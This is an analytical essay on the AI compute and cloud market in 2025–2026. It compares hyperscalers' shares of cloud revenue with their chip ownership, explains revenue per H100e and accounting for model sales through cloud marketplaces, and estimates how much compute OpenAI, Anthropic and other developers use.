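Cloud revenue comes from customers, so it might be fairer to compare it with merchant compute, the chips that owners offer for rent. No company publishes this figure, so the results of the following scenario depend on assumptions.

The best evidence of how much compute goes to cloud is for Google. Alphabet's chief financial officer said that "approximately half or just over half" of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to its cloud division. The scenario applies a share of one half to Google's fleet at the end of 2025. It counts all the chips of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, and none of Meta's or xAI's. It leaves out Chinese companies at first. For the 3.3 million H100e that belong to everyone else, it considers both extremes, counting all of them or none.

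| Owner | Part of fleet counted | Merchant compute (million H100e) | Share if no one else rents out chips | Share if everyone else rents out all their chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | all | 3.45 | 33% | 25% |
| Google | half | 2.5 | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | all | 2.5 | 24% | 18% |
| Oracle | all | 1.05 | 10% | 8% |
| CoreWeave | all | 0.85 | 8% | 6% |
| Everyone else | none or all | 0 or 3.3 | 0% | 24% |
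| **Top three together** | | 8.45 | 82% | 62% |

The HHI is about 2,450 in the first case and about 1,410 in the second, so merchant compute looks either much more concentrated than cloud revenue or slightly less, depending on how small owners are treated. Neither case is realistic, since some small owners rent out their chips and others don't. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds, which are in the rental business, may own a majority of the Nvidia compute it hasn't assigned to an owner, while laboratories and companies such as Tesla bought chips for themselves. If half of the small owners' chips are for rent, the top three have about 70% of merchant compute.

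Including China would lower that figure. Synergy's market is worldwide and includes Alibaba and Tencent, which presumably rent out some of their AI chips. If Chinese companies and everyone else offered all their chips for rent, the top three's share would fall to 57%. Their 63% share of cloud revenue is therefore well inside the range for merchant compute, but the range is so wide that most guesses would fall within it.

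The scenario overstates how much compute Microsoft and Amazon rent out, because both use some of their chips for their own products and AI laboratories. If each kept a quarter, the top three's combined share would fall by only three to five points, because the total would shrink too. Their order would be less clear, with Microsoft at 2.6 million H100e for rent, Google at 2.5 million and Amazon at 1.9 million.

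Amazon could be first in merchant compute, though not in owned compute. For that, Microsoft would have to keep more than 28% of its chips for itself while Amazon kept almost none, and Google's cloud customers would have to get slightly less than half of its fleet. Epoch AI has found nothing that suggests such a difference between Microsoft and Amazon. It describes both companies' in-house laboratories as much less advanced than Google's or Meta's, and says it is unclear how much compute each company devotes to renting, research and its own products. It considers it almost certain that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest AI clouds, in some order.

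The scenario also counts the chips that Microsoft rents from neoclouds for its own customers as the neoclouds' chips. Counting them as Microsoft's would raise the top three's share and make it even harder for Amazon to come first.

### Different trends

The published trends seem to go in opposite directions. According to Synergy Research Group, the top three's share of cloud revenue in the third quarter was 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024, 63% in 2025 and 61% again in 2026. The five hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

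These figures cover different periods. In 2024 and 2025, which both series cover, the revenue share rose by only a point or two and the compute share by eight points. The revenue share fell in 2026, for which Epoch AI has no finished ownership estimates. The hyperscalers' share of compute may have fallen then too, since their share of Nvidia's sales was already falling at the turn of the year.

They also cover different companies. The table uses the same five for both measures, with Meta's cloud revenue counted as zero.

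| Share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | Q1 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q4 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | – | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Owned compute | 63% | – | 71% | – |

On this basis, the five companies' revenue share has barely changed in almost two years, while their share of the world's AI chips has increased substantially.

By March 2024 chipmakers had sold perhaps 2 to 3 million H100e, and the five owned 63% of them. To reach 71% of 20 million by the end of 2025, they must have bought about 72% of everything sold in between. Their overall share soon came close to their share of new purchases because the old stock was so small. Their overall share could fall just as quickly if other buyers bought a larger share of the chips sold in 2026, when chipmakers were on course to sell more than in all previous years combined.

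The top three's combined revenue share also doesn't show changes among them. Amazon's lead over Google shrank from 18 percentage points in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 14 a year later, and to 10 by the third quarter of 2026, according to the shares Haranas reported. As the leaders became more equal, the HHI for revenue fell from about 1,475 to about 1,360 in three quarters, which is a clearer change than the two-point drop in the top three's share.

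Most of these movements brought revenue shares closer to the compute shares of late 2025. The cloud sellers that had a larger share of compute than of revenue all gained revenue share over the next three quarters. Google gained two percentage points, Oracle and CoreWeave gained one each, and SpaceX, with xAI's chips, went from less than 1% to 3%. Amazon and Microsoft, which had a smaller share of compute than of revenue, lost two points each. Rounding could exaggerate the one-point changes, and three quarters is a short period for testing the pattern. Anthropic doesn't fit it, since it went from outside the top twenty to 2% of cloud revenue while owning very few chips.

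## Why does a dollar of cloud revenue stand for such different amounts of compute?

At the end of 2025 Amazon earned twice as much as Google from cloud services and owned half as much AI compute. Several things could cause a mismatch like that, and a simple formula keeps them apart. A cloud company earns part of its revenue from services that need no AI chips and the rest from its chips:

revenue = non-AI revenue + price × billed fraction × rented fraction × owned compute

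Price is what a customer pays for one H100e over a whole quarter. The rented fraction is the share of a company's compute that it offers to outside customers, and the billed fraction is the share of that compute's time that customers pay for.

Suppose a company owns 1 million H100e and offers half of them to customers at $2 an hour, which comes to $4,380 a quarter for an H100e billed every hour. If it bills 80% of the hours, its chips bring in $4,380 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 million, or about $1.75 billion. If it also earns $3 billion that quarter from storage and web hosting, its revenue is about $4.75 billion, or about $4,750 for every H100e it owns.

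That last figure, revenue per H100e, determines how well revenue shares track compute shares:

revenue share ÷ compute share = company's revenue per H100e ÷ whole market's revenue per H100e

A company's share of cloud revenue equals its share of installed AI compute only if its cloud revenue per H100e matches the market's. This can happen by accident, for example if the company has a large storage business but keeps most of its chips for itself. The two shares cannot be equal for every company if any company has chips but no cloud customers, because its cloud revenue per H100e is zero.

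### Revenue per H100e at the end of 2025

The table divides Synergy Research Group's revenue estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025 by Epoch AI's ownership estimates. The last two columns are calculated as if each company rented out its whole fleet at $2 per H100e per hour and billed 80% of the hours. Each H100e would then have earned about $3,500 in the quarter.

| Company | Cloud revenue ($ billion) | Owned compute (million H100e) | Revenue per H100e | Rental income from the whole fleet ($ billion) | Rental income as a share of cloud revenue |
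|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33.3 | 2.5 | $13,300 | 8.8 | 26% |
| Microsoft | 25.0 | 3.45 | $7,200 | 12.1 | 48% |
| Oracle | 3.6 | 1.05 | $3,400 | 3.7 | 103% |
| Google | 16.7 | 5.0 | $3,300 | 17.5 | 105% |
| CoreWeave | 1.5 | 0.85 | $1,800 | 3.0 | about 200% |
| Meta | none | 2.25 | none | 7.9 | – |
| Whole market | 119.1 | 20 | $6,000 | 70 | 59% |

At $2 an hour, renting out AI chips could account for at most about a quarter of Amazon's cloud revenue, and less if Amazon used some of the chips itself. At $3 an hour, it could account for 39%. If Amazon owned 3.1 million H100e, about the most that Epoch AI's evidence allows, the share at $2 would be a third. Under any of these assumptions, most of Amazon's cloud revenue didn't come from renting out AI chips.

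A share above 100% is impossible, so at least one assumption is wrong for Google and CoreWeave. Oracle's excess could come from rounding, since a published share of 3% could represent anything from $3.0 billion to $4.2 billion. Google doesn't rent out its whole fleet. CoreWeave rents out nearly all of its fleet, so it must charge less than $2 per H100e, bill fewer hours than assumed, or both.

### Ordinary computing and storage

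If Amazon's chips brought in no more than $8.8 billion in the quarter, its other cloud services brought in at least $24.6 billion. Amazon spent years building that business before AI chips mattered much, and Haranas notes that AWS has led the world cloud market for well over a decade. Synergy compares growth in late 2025 with growth in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, when the market was less than half as large. Almost none of the AI chips now in use existed then, so cloud revenue came from ordinary servers, storage and databases. Most of those customers presumably stayed.

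Ordinary cloud services seem to account for most of the gap between Microsoft's and CoreWeave's cloud revenue per H100e. Microsoft's total cloud revenue per H100e was four times CoreWeave's, but its AI revenue per H100e was only about one and a half times CoreWeave's. Microsoft reported AI revenue of a little over $9 billion a quarter for early 2026, or about $2,700 for each of the 3.45 million H100e it owned at the start of the year. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's AI figure may include software subscriptions.

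Looking only at growth also reduces the effect of the older business. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, quarterly spending on cloud infrastructure services rose by about $49 billion. Synergy's market shares imply that Amazon and Google each took about 21% of the increase and Microsoft 14%, although rounding could change each figure by up to three percentage points. At the end of 2025, Amazon owned about 12% of the world's AI compute, Google 25% and Microsoft 17%. Each company's share of revenue growth is closer to its share of compute than its share of total revenue is, much closer for Amazon and Google but only slightly for Microsoft.

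Growth in cloud revenue is still an imperfect proxy for AI revenue, because AI has also raised sales of ordinary cloud services. A company that sells a lot of storage can profit from the AI boom without buying many more chips.

### Chips that owners keep for themselves

Google's cloud revenue is $6,700 per H100e if we count only the roughly half of its chips that serve its cloud division. That is close to Microsoft's $7,200, which counts its whole fleet. If Microsoft kept a quarter of its chips for its own use, excluding them would raise its figure to $9,700, so the two companies' figures may be close partly by chance.

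The same adjustment explains half of the fourfold gap between Amazon and Google. If Amazon kept no chips for itself, each company had about 2.5 million H100e for customers, and Amazon earned twice as much cloud revenue. If both companies charged $2 per H100e-hour and billed customers for 80% of the available hours, each would have made $8.8 billion from chip rental. Amazon's other cloud revenue would have been about $24.6 billion, three times Google's $7.9 billion.

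Google's cloud half isn't all rental either, because the division also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which content or advertisement a person sees next, are the main reason Meta could own 2.25 million H100e and have no cloud revenue. Those behind an Instagram feed are now large transformers, like the models behind chatbots, and need many AI chips. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates divided Meta's compute about equally between recommender systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. Meta shifted its priorities towards frontier AI later that year, so the recommender share has probably shrunk.

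Meta earns money from these chips through advertising. It also rents more capacity, and in late 2025 it began signing large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Its spending raises those companies' shares of cloud revenue, while its own larger fleet generates none.

Revenue can rise quickly when an owner starts renting out chips it already has, as SpaceX's accounts show. Its AI division, which includes xAI, had $813 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and $7.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic began renting Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for its own models. In the second quarter of 2026, cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in revenue, SiliconANGLE reported.

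Some of the increase came from new chips, since SpaceX's compute capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June. But revenue nearly tripled in the following three months, and it's very unlikely that capacity did too. The third quarter was the first full quarter of the Anthropic agreement, and it also included the purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Cursor among the sources of growth, alongside computing leases and the Grok models.

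### The price of an hour

Customers pay very different amounts for the same computing power. The prices per H100e-hour in the table are estimates based on total payments, and they assume that customers paid for every hour of the year. The estimates for CoreWeave and OpenAI use the average of each company's running fleet at the start and end of 2025. Each of CoreWeave's original 250,000 GPUs is counted as one H100e.

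| Payment | Amount per year | Compute | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers to CoreWeave, 2025 | $5.1 billion | 516,000 H100e | $1.13 |
| OpenAI to its cloud suppliers, 2025 | $16 billion | 1.06 million H100e | $1.72 |
| Anthropic to SpaceX, full rate in the May 2026 agreement | $15 billion | 325,000 GPUs | $2.11 to $5.71 |

The assumed $2 an hour, with 80% of hours billed, averages $1.60 across all hours, which is between CoreWeave's price and OpenAI's. Both fleets probably grew faster late in the year. Assuming steady percentage growth would raise the two estimates to about $1.25 and $2.03 and leave the gap between them much the same.

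The price range for SpaceX is wide because the mix of chips is uncertain. At the top of the range, Anthropic would get only the 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1, which understates the compute because the agreement also covers part of Colossus 2. At the bottom, every GPU would be worth 2.5 H100e, like one of Nvidia's newest chips, which overstates the compute because Colossus 1 holds older models. Even the bottom of the range is above the average price that OpenAI seems to have paid. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

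Part of the variation arises because newer chips can rent for less per unit of compute. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a B300 for $3, as in Epoch AI's check on CoreWeave's revenue, the B300 costs $1.20 per H100e-hour, because it does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100. A company that replaces old chips with new ones can therefore increase its compute faster than its revenue. This helps explain why CoreWeave, which more than doubled its power capacity in 2025 and filled it mostly with new chips, earns so little per H100e.

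Contract terms affect the price too. A provider would normally charge more for a contract that can end on 90 days' notice, like Anthropic's, than for a commitment of several years. Anthropic also needed the capacity quickly, which may have raised its price. OpenAI's $16 billion may include payments for storage and ordinary servers as well as chips, which would make its price per H100e look too high.

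Prices also change over time. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. If the price rises from $2 to $2.60 and 80% of hours are still billed, an H100e earns about $4,600 a quarter instead of $3,500. A provider whose contracts came up for renewal could therefore gain revenue share without installing more chips, while one with long contracts at 2025 prices would seem to fall behind.

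Customers sometimes pay for chips that sit idle. Anthropic has minimum payments to its suppliers, and if it spends less than it promised Google, "we must pay Google the difference," according to its draft prospectus, quoted in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Under such a contract, the billed fraction can stay at 100% when the customer's use of the chips falls. Revenue then measures what the customer reserved or was obliged to buy, and is a poor measure of how much computing took place.

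### Paying for the model as well as the chips

A customer who rents a GPU pays for the hardware and its upkeep, while one who pays to use Claude or GPT also pays for the model. How much of the price of using a model goes to compute depends on the developer's success. Anthropic's accounts show this unusually clearly. The table uses quarterly figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and Dina's figure for compute spending in 2025.

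| Period | Anthropic's revenue ($ billion) | Spending on compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| All of 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | $0.63 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.5 | $2.08 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute increased fivefold in five quarters. Applying the 2025 ratio to its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would give an estimate of its compute more than three times the actual amount.

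The ratio means that more than half of what Anthropic's customers paid in that quarter went to something other than compute. It isn't a profit margin on model access, because compute spending includes research and training, which bring in revenue later if at all, and revenue includes subscriptions to finished products.

The large cloud companies also sell access to their own and other developers' models. Epoch AI estimates that the chips these companies use to run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on their cloud platforms would add roughly 25% to each developer's compute, with an upper limit of 50% for OpenAI. On Microsoft's platform, OpenAI gets part of the revenue but doesn't operate the chips.

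Chip counts are hard to infer from platform revenue because two cloud companies with identical fleets could report very different AI revenue if one sold access to a popular model and the other rented out bare chips. CoreWeave mostly rents out bare chips, which is another reason for its low revenue per H100e.

### Chips that have not started earning

The ownership estimates count most chips from the date of sale, but a chip generates no revenue until it is running. If every chip took three months to start running, the running stock would have grown from about 12 million to 16 million H100e during the fourth quarter of 2025. The average for the quarter would have been about 14 million, or 70% of the 20 million H100e that owners had bought by the end of the quarter.

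Even with no delay, the average would be only 18 million, or 90%, because owners bought many of the chips partway through the quarter. In a growing business, dividing a quarter's revenue by the fleet at the end of the quarter understates what each chip earns. With a three-month delay, the $3,500 in the earlier calculation falls to about $2,450, and the maximum share of Amazon's revenue that could come from chip rental falls from 26% to 18%.

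A delay that all companies share doesn't change their relative positions. If one company installs chips immediately and another takes three months, the first earns about 1.3 times as much per H100e (90% ÷ 70%). This gap is small compared with Amazon's fourfold lead over Google, or the difference between a company that rents out its chips and one that doesn't. The delay matters most for a company whose fleet is growing unusually fast, such as SpaceX in 2026.

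### One set of chips, two cloud providers

The formula so far is based on the assumption that a company earns its AI revenue from chips it owns. But Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers in the third quarter of 2026 included both SpaceX and Anthropic, and both earned revenue from some of the same chips.

The first payment in the chain is from Anthropic to SpaceX. SpaceX's June prospectus puts the full rate at $1.25 billion a month, which is $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX's 3% share of a $168 billion market is about $5.0 billion, or $4.2 billion to $5.9 billion allowing for rounding. At the full rate, Anthropic alone would therefore provide between about two thirds and nine tenths of SpaceX's cloud revenue.

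Synergy's estimate is consistent with SpaceX's accounts. Cloud agreements made up 62.5% of the AI division's revenue in the second quarter. The same proportion of the third quarter's $7.56 billion would be $4.7 billion, or 2.8% of the market. The rest of the division's revenue presumably came from products such as Grok and Cursor, some of which Synergy would classify as finished software.

The second payment goes from Anthropic's customers to Anthropic. Anthropic's 2% market share means cloud revenue of $2.5 billion to $4.2 billion, but *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts its total revenue for the quarter at about $16.9 billion. Synergy therefore counts only 15% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue as cloud infrastructure services. It may well exclude subscriptions, and it may also credit some of Anthropic's sales through cloud companies to those companies. If Synergy counted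 all of Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic would have 10% of the market and rank fourth, ahead of Oracle and Alibaba, despite owning very few chips.

Synergy counts some revenue twice, because Anthropic buys compute from cloud companies to produce the revenue that Synergy counts as Anthropic's. If that compute costs 48% of the revenue, as compute did across Anthropic in the second quarter, the double counting comes to between $1.2 billion and $2.0 billion, or about 1% of the market. OpenAI, Snowflake and others may add to it.

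Adding companies' cloud revenue shares doesn't measure how much compute they control if they share control of the same machines. SpaceX's 3% and Anthropic's 2% add up to 5% of cloud revenue, but the two companies don't control separate sets of machines, because SpaceX owns the chips and Anthropic decides what to run on them.

One contract could also move the shares considerably. Anthropic now expects its payments to SpaceX to reach $3.1 billion a month (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). That is $9.3 billion a quarter, which is more than SpaceX's AI division earned in the third quarter and equal to 5.5% of that quarter's cloud market. SpaceX could pass Oracle in the ranking because of this one customer, and fall back if Anthropic left.

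Outsiders can trace the payments in this case because SpaceX disclosed the contract separately. Anthropic's larger arrangements with Google and Amazon are harder to trace. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found them only within broader entries in the suppliers' filings, such as the total value of Google's outstanding cloud orders.

### Capacity that Microsoft rents and rents out again

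Microsoft gets some of its AI capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, as Epoch AI notes in its FAQ on chip ownership. The formula then needs another term, because Microsoft earns revenue on chips that belong to someone else:

AI revenue = price × billed fraction × (rented fraction × owned compute + compute leased from others)

The ownership data doesn't include Microsoft's total for such leases at the end of 2025, so the amount has to be assumed. If Microsoft leased 345,000 H100e, a tenth of what it owned, they would bring in about $1.2 billion a quarter at $3,500 each, or 5% of its cloud revenue. Dividing that revenue by Microsoft's owned and leased compute combined would reduce the figure from $7,200 per H100e to $6,600.

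Microsoft and the neocloud would both record revenue from the same chips. If the neocloud charged Microsoft $1.0 billion and Microsoft charged customers $1.2 billion, their revenues would total $2.2 billion, though the customers had spent only $1.2 billion. The ownership data list the chips once, under the neocloud. Leasing therefore makes revenue shares overstate how much compute Microsoft owns, while the neocloud's wholesale price makes its revenue per H100e look low.

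Some spending on AI compute may never appear as cloud revenue. Dina reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed about $161.2 billion in equipment leases tied to Broadcom, Google's TPU supplier. That is more than Anthropic had committed to spend with either Google ($111.1 billion) or Amazon ($110 billion). An equipment lease isn't a cloud service, so as these chips arrive, Anthropic could gain a great deal of compute without its lease payments counting as any cloud provider's revenue.

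### Selling models through other companies' clouds

Many of Anthropic's customers buy access to Claude through a cloud company they already use. In 2025, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales, or 47% of its revenue, went through Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting of the draft prospectus. The share was 11% in 2023. In the first half of 2026, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

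The cloud company often collects the customer's payment. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in distribution fees for the year, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their platforms. Fried observes that the large cloud companies earn both this fee and the payment for compute.

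Under an accounting rule, the company that controls a service before the customer receives it is the principal and records the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges the sale is an agent and records its fee. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service, so it records cloud-marketplace sales in full (gross) and treats the cloud company's fee as a marketing expense.

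The choice can change recorded revenue a lot, even though the customer pays the same amount. The table shows an example in which a customer spends $100 on Claude. It assumes that the compute costs Anthropic $48 (the average proportion in the second quarter of 2026) and that a marketplace takes $16 (the average in 2025).

| How the sale takes place | Anthropic's revenue | Cloud companies' revenue | Combined revenue |
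|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sells directly | $100 | $48 for compute | $148 |
| A cloud company acts as agent | $100 | $16 fee and $48 for compute | $164 |
| A cloud company acts as principal | $84 | $100 sale and $48 for compute | $232 |

Anthropic's accounting matches the middle row. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would normally record only their fees for the same sales, although each company makes its own accounting judgement.

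According to 龙, OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's use of gross accounting inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows the established rules. Deducting the distribution fees would lower Anthropic's 2025 revenue by $351 million, or about 8%. At the sales pace of the second quarter of 2026, the deduction would be about $3.7 billion a year if the fee stayed at 16% and applied to half of all sales. OpenAI's claim of "billions" is therefore plausible as an annual rate in 2026 but far too high for 2025.

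The dispute also affects comparisons between the two developers. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that OpenAI accounts for certain cloud sales differently from Anthropic, so a dollar of reported revenue represents a different amount of customer spending at each company. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted in June that regulators and institutional investors would examine the question closely.

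For cloud market shares, how the cloud companies and Synergy count these sales matters more. In the first half of 2026, about $8 billion of Anthropic's sales went through the three marketplaces, and the fees on them would have been about $1.3 billion at the 2025 rate. The whole cloud market totaled $272 billion over those six months. Counting the full sales as the cloud companies' revenue, instead of just the fees, would add roughly 2.5 percentage points to the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their published share fell by two points in the third quarter of 2026, and a change in how Synergy or the companies classify one developer's sales could move it by at least that much.

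## Who uses the compute that cloud companies own?

Figures for chip ownership don't identify who trains models on the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in them because they rent nearly all the chips they use. At the end of 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 7 million H100 equivalents, over a third of the world's AI compute, and rented much of it to these two developers.

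Epoch AI's dataset *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers have for research, training and inference: OpenAI and Anthropic, which are independent, and Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which belong to larger companies. The estimates include idle chips. The table gives the estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Used compute (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of 16 million H100e running | Main evidence |
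|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | Google's fleet, divided by estimate |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | Meta's fleet, divided by estimate |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | Chip counts at its two main sites |
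| **All five** | 6.13 | – | 38% | |

The five developers' 6.13 million H100e were 31% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold. Their 38% share of running chips is the fairer figure, because a developer can only use chips that are running. That figure assumes that chips take three months to install. If they took six, only 12 million H100e would have been running, but the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta would fall too, because Epoch AI derives them from chip sales. The five developers' total would then be about 5.6 million, or 47% of the 12 million. On either assumption, the five used less than half of the world's running AI compute.

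Use therefore looks much less concentrated than ownership, where the five largest companies have 71%. Part of the difference is that, for Google and Meta, the dataset counts only their AI laboratories. If we include everything these two companies ran for themselves, such as advertising and recommender systems, Google used about 2.3 million H100e and Meta about 1.8 million. The five would then have 48% of running compute, and Google would replace OpenAI as the largest user.

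No one has a full breakdown of who uses the rest of the compute. Epoch AI suggests that some of it goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models (models anyone can download), and systems for images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI also doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give their own laboratories.

### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

OpenAI has disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that these figures refer to IT power. Epoch's model uses 1.95 gigawatts for the end of 2025, after small allowances for rounding and error.

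OpenAI relied almost entirely on Nvidia chips and rented them on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity contained the models Nvidia was selling at about that time. The mix matters because newer chips do more with each watt. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, while a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e:

- H100: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 690 H100e per megawatt
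- GB200: 1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100e per megawatt

OpenAI's power capacity implies a total of 1.74 million H100e, at an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI gets nearly the same total, 1.64 million, by converting OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion at typical rental prices. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

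Anthropic has published no comparable power figures for those years. Epoch AI's estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from an OpenAI memo to its investors. OpenAI has promoted its lead in compute to investors, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than the rest of the fleet.

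Anthropic must have had more compute than its 2025 cloud spending suggests. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, although the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. At OpenAI's cost per H100e, that spending would have paid for about 0.7 million H100e. But two Amazon campuses alone, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Cheaper chips, or a fleet that grew mostly late in the year, could explain the low spending.

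The estimate for Google DeepMind depends on how Google divides its chips. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which Epoch AI estimates 69% were running. About half of Google's compute serves its cloud division. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind's models took 35% of this half, for business customers, and that its models and research took 57% of the other half:

4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

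The 35% and 57% are largely guesses, though Alphabet's accounts offer some support. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on research and development. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud division, because the two together would leave little for Gemini's consumer products, search and advertising.

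Epoch AI estimates the compute of Meta's laboratory in a similar way, giving it about half of Meta's running chips and a small amount of rented capacity. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because Epoch AI counted 554,000 H100e at two sites and had to guess only the remaining 10%.

These ranges leave some of the order uncertain. Google DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI, but OpenAI almost certainly had more than Anthropic, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

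### Chips that serve another company's model

Cloud companies use their own chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for customers, and the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue. It leaves them out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's chips and, before 2026, recorded only 20% of the revenue. OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since it and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

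Epoch AI says in its documentation that the choice could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%, though its earlier analysis allowed for up to 50% for OpenAI. Adding 25% would bring OpenAI's total to 2.2 million H100e, and adding 50% would bring it to 2.6 million. Removing 10% from Anthropic's would leave 1.07 million.

The published figures therefore treat these chips differently for the two developers. They show OpenAI with 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. The ratio rises to 1.6 if we exclude the chips for both, and to 1.8 if we include them for both, at 25% for OpenAI.

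Epoch AI's 10% estimate for Anthropic is probably too low. It is based on roughly $1 billion of sales through cloud companies in 2025, but Anthropic's draft prospectus lists $2.16 billion, or 47% of revenue. Epoch AI has also estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute that year, 40% of it ($2.7 billion) on inference. If sales through cloud companies needed as much compute per dollar as direct sales, they used 47% of that 40%, or 19% of Anthropic's compute. Some of these sales may have run on capacity that Anthropic manages itself, which would lower the figure.

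### A growing share for two tenants

Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $5.6 billion in the second and $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic has therefore nearly caught up in spending, but it may be further behind in chips, because rental prices have risen and it seems to pay SpaceX a high price.

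Epoch AI expects the two developers' share of the world's compute to keep rising. Its argument is that their revenue and funding let them expand faster than the industry as a whole. Suppose they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. After t years they have

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

That gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

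Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made a bolder forecast in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said Anthropic and OpenAI would take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027, and would control most of the world's usable compute towards the end of 2028. The table tests this forecast, starting with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 and assuming that running compute triples every year.

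| End of year | World's running compute (million H100e) | Two developers' part of the year's additions | Their compute (million H100e) | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | – | 2.9 | 18% |
| 2026 | 48 | 30% | 12.5 | 26% |
| 2027 | 144 | 45% | 56 | 39% |
| 2028 | 432 | 56% | 217 | 50% |

They would need the 56% in the last row to reach half of the total. That is only moderately above the 40% to 50% that Patel expected for 2027, so the forecast is plausible if the trend continues. Epoch AI's formula gives a little under half at about the same date.

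Patel also gave reasons why the trend might not continue. At the time of the interview, a megawatt of compute cost about $10 million to $15 million a year. To get 70% of the world's supply, the developers might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, because even a small company can make money at current prices by running an open-weight model. Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much. Regulation or safety concerns could also keep the developers from releasing their best models, which would reduce how much they could pay for compute.

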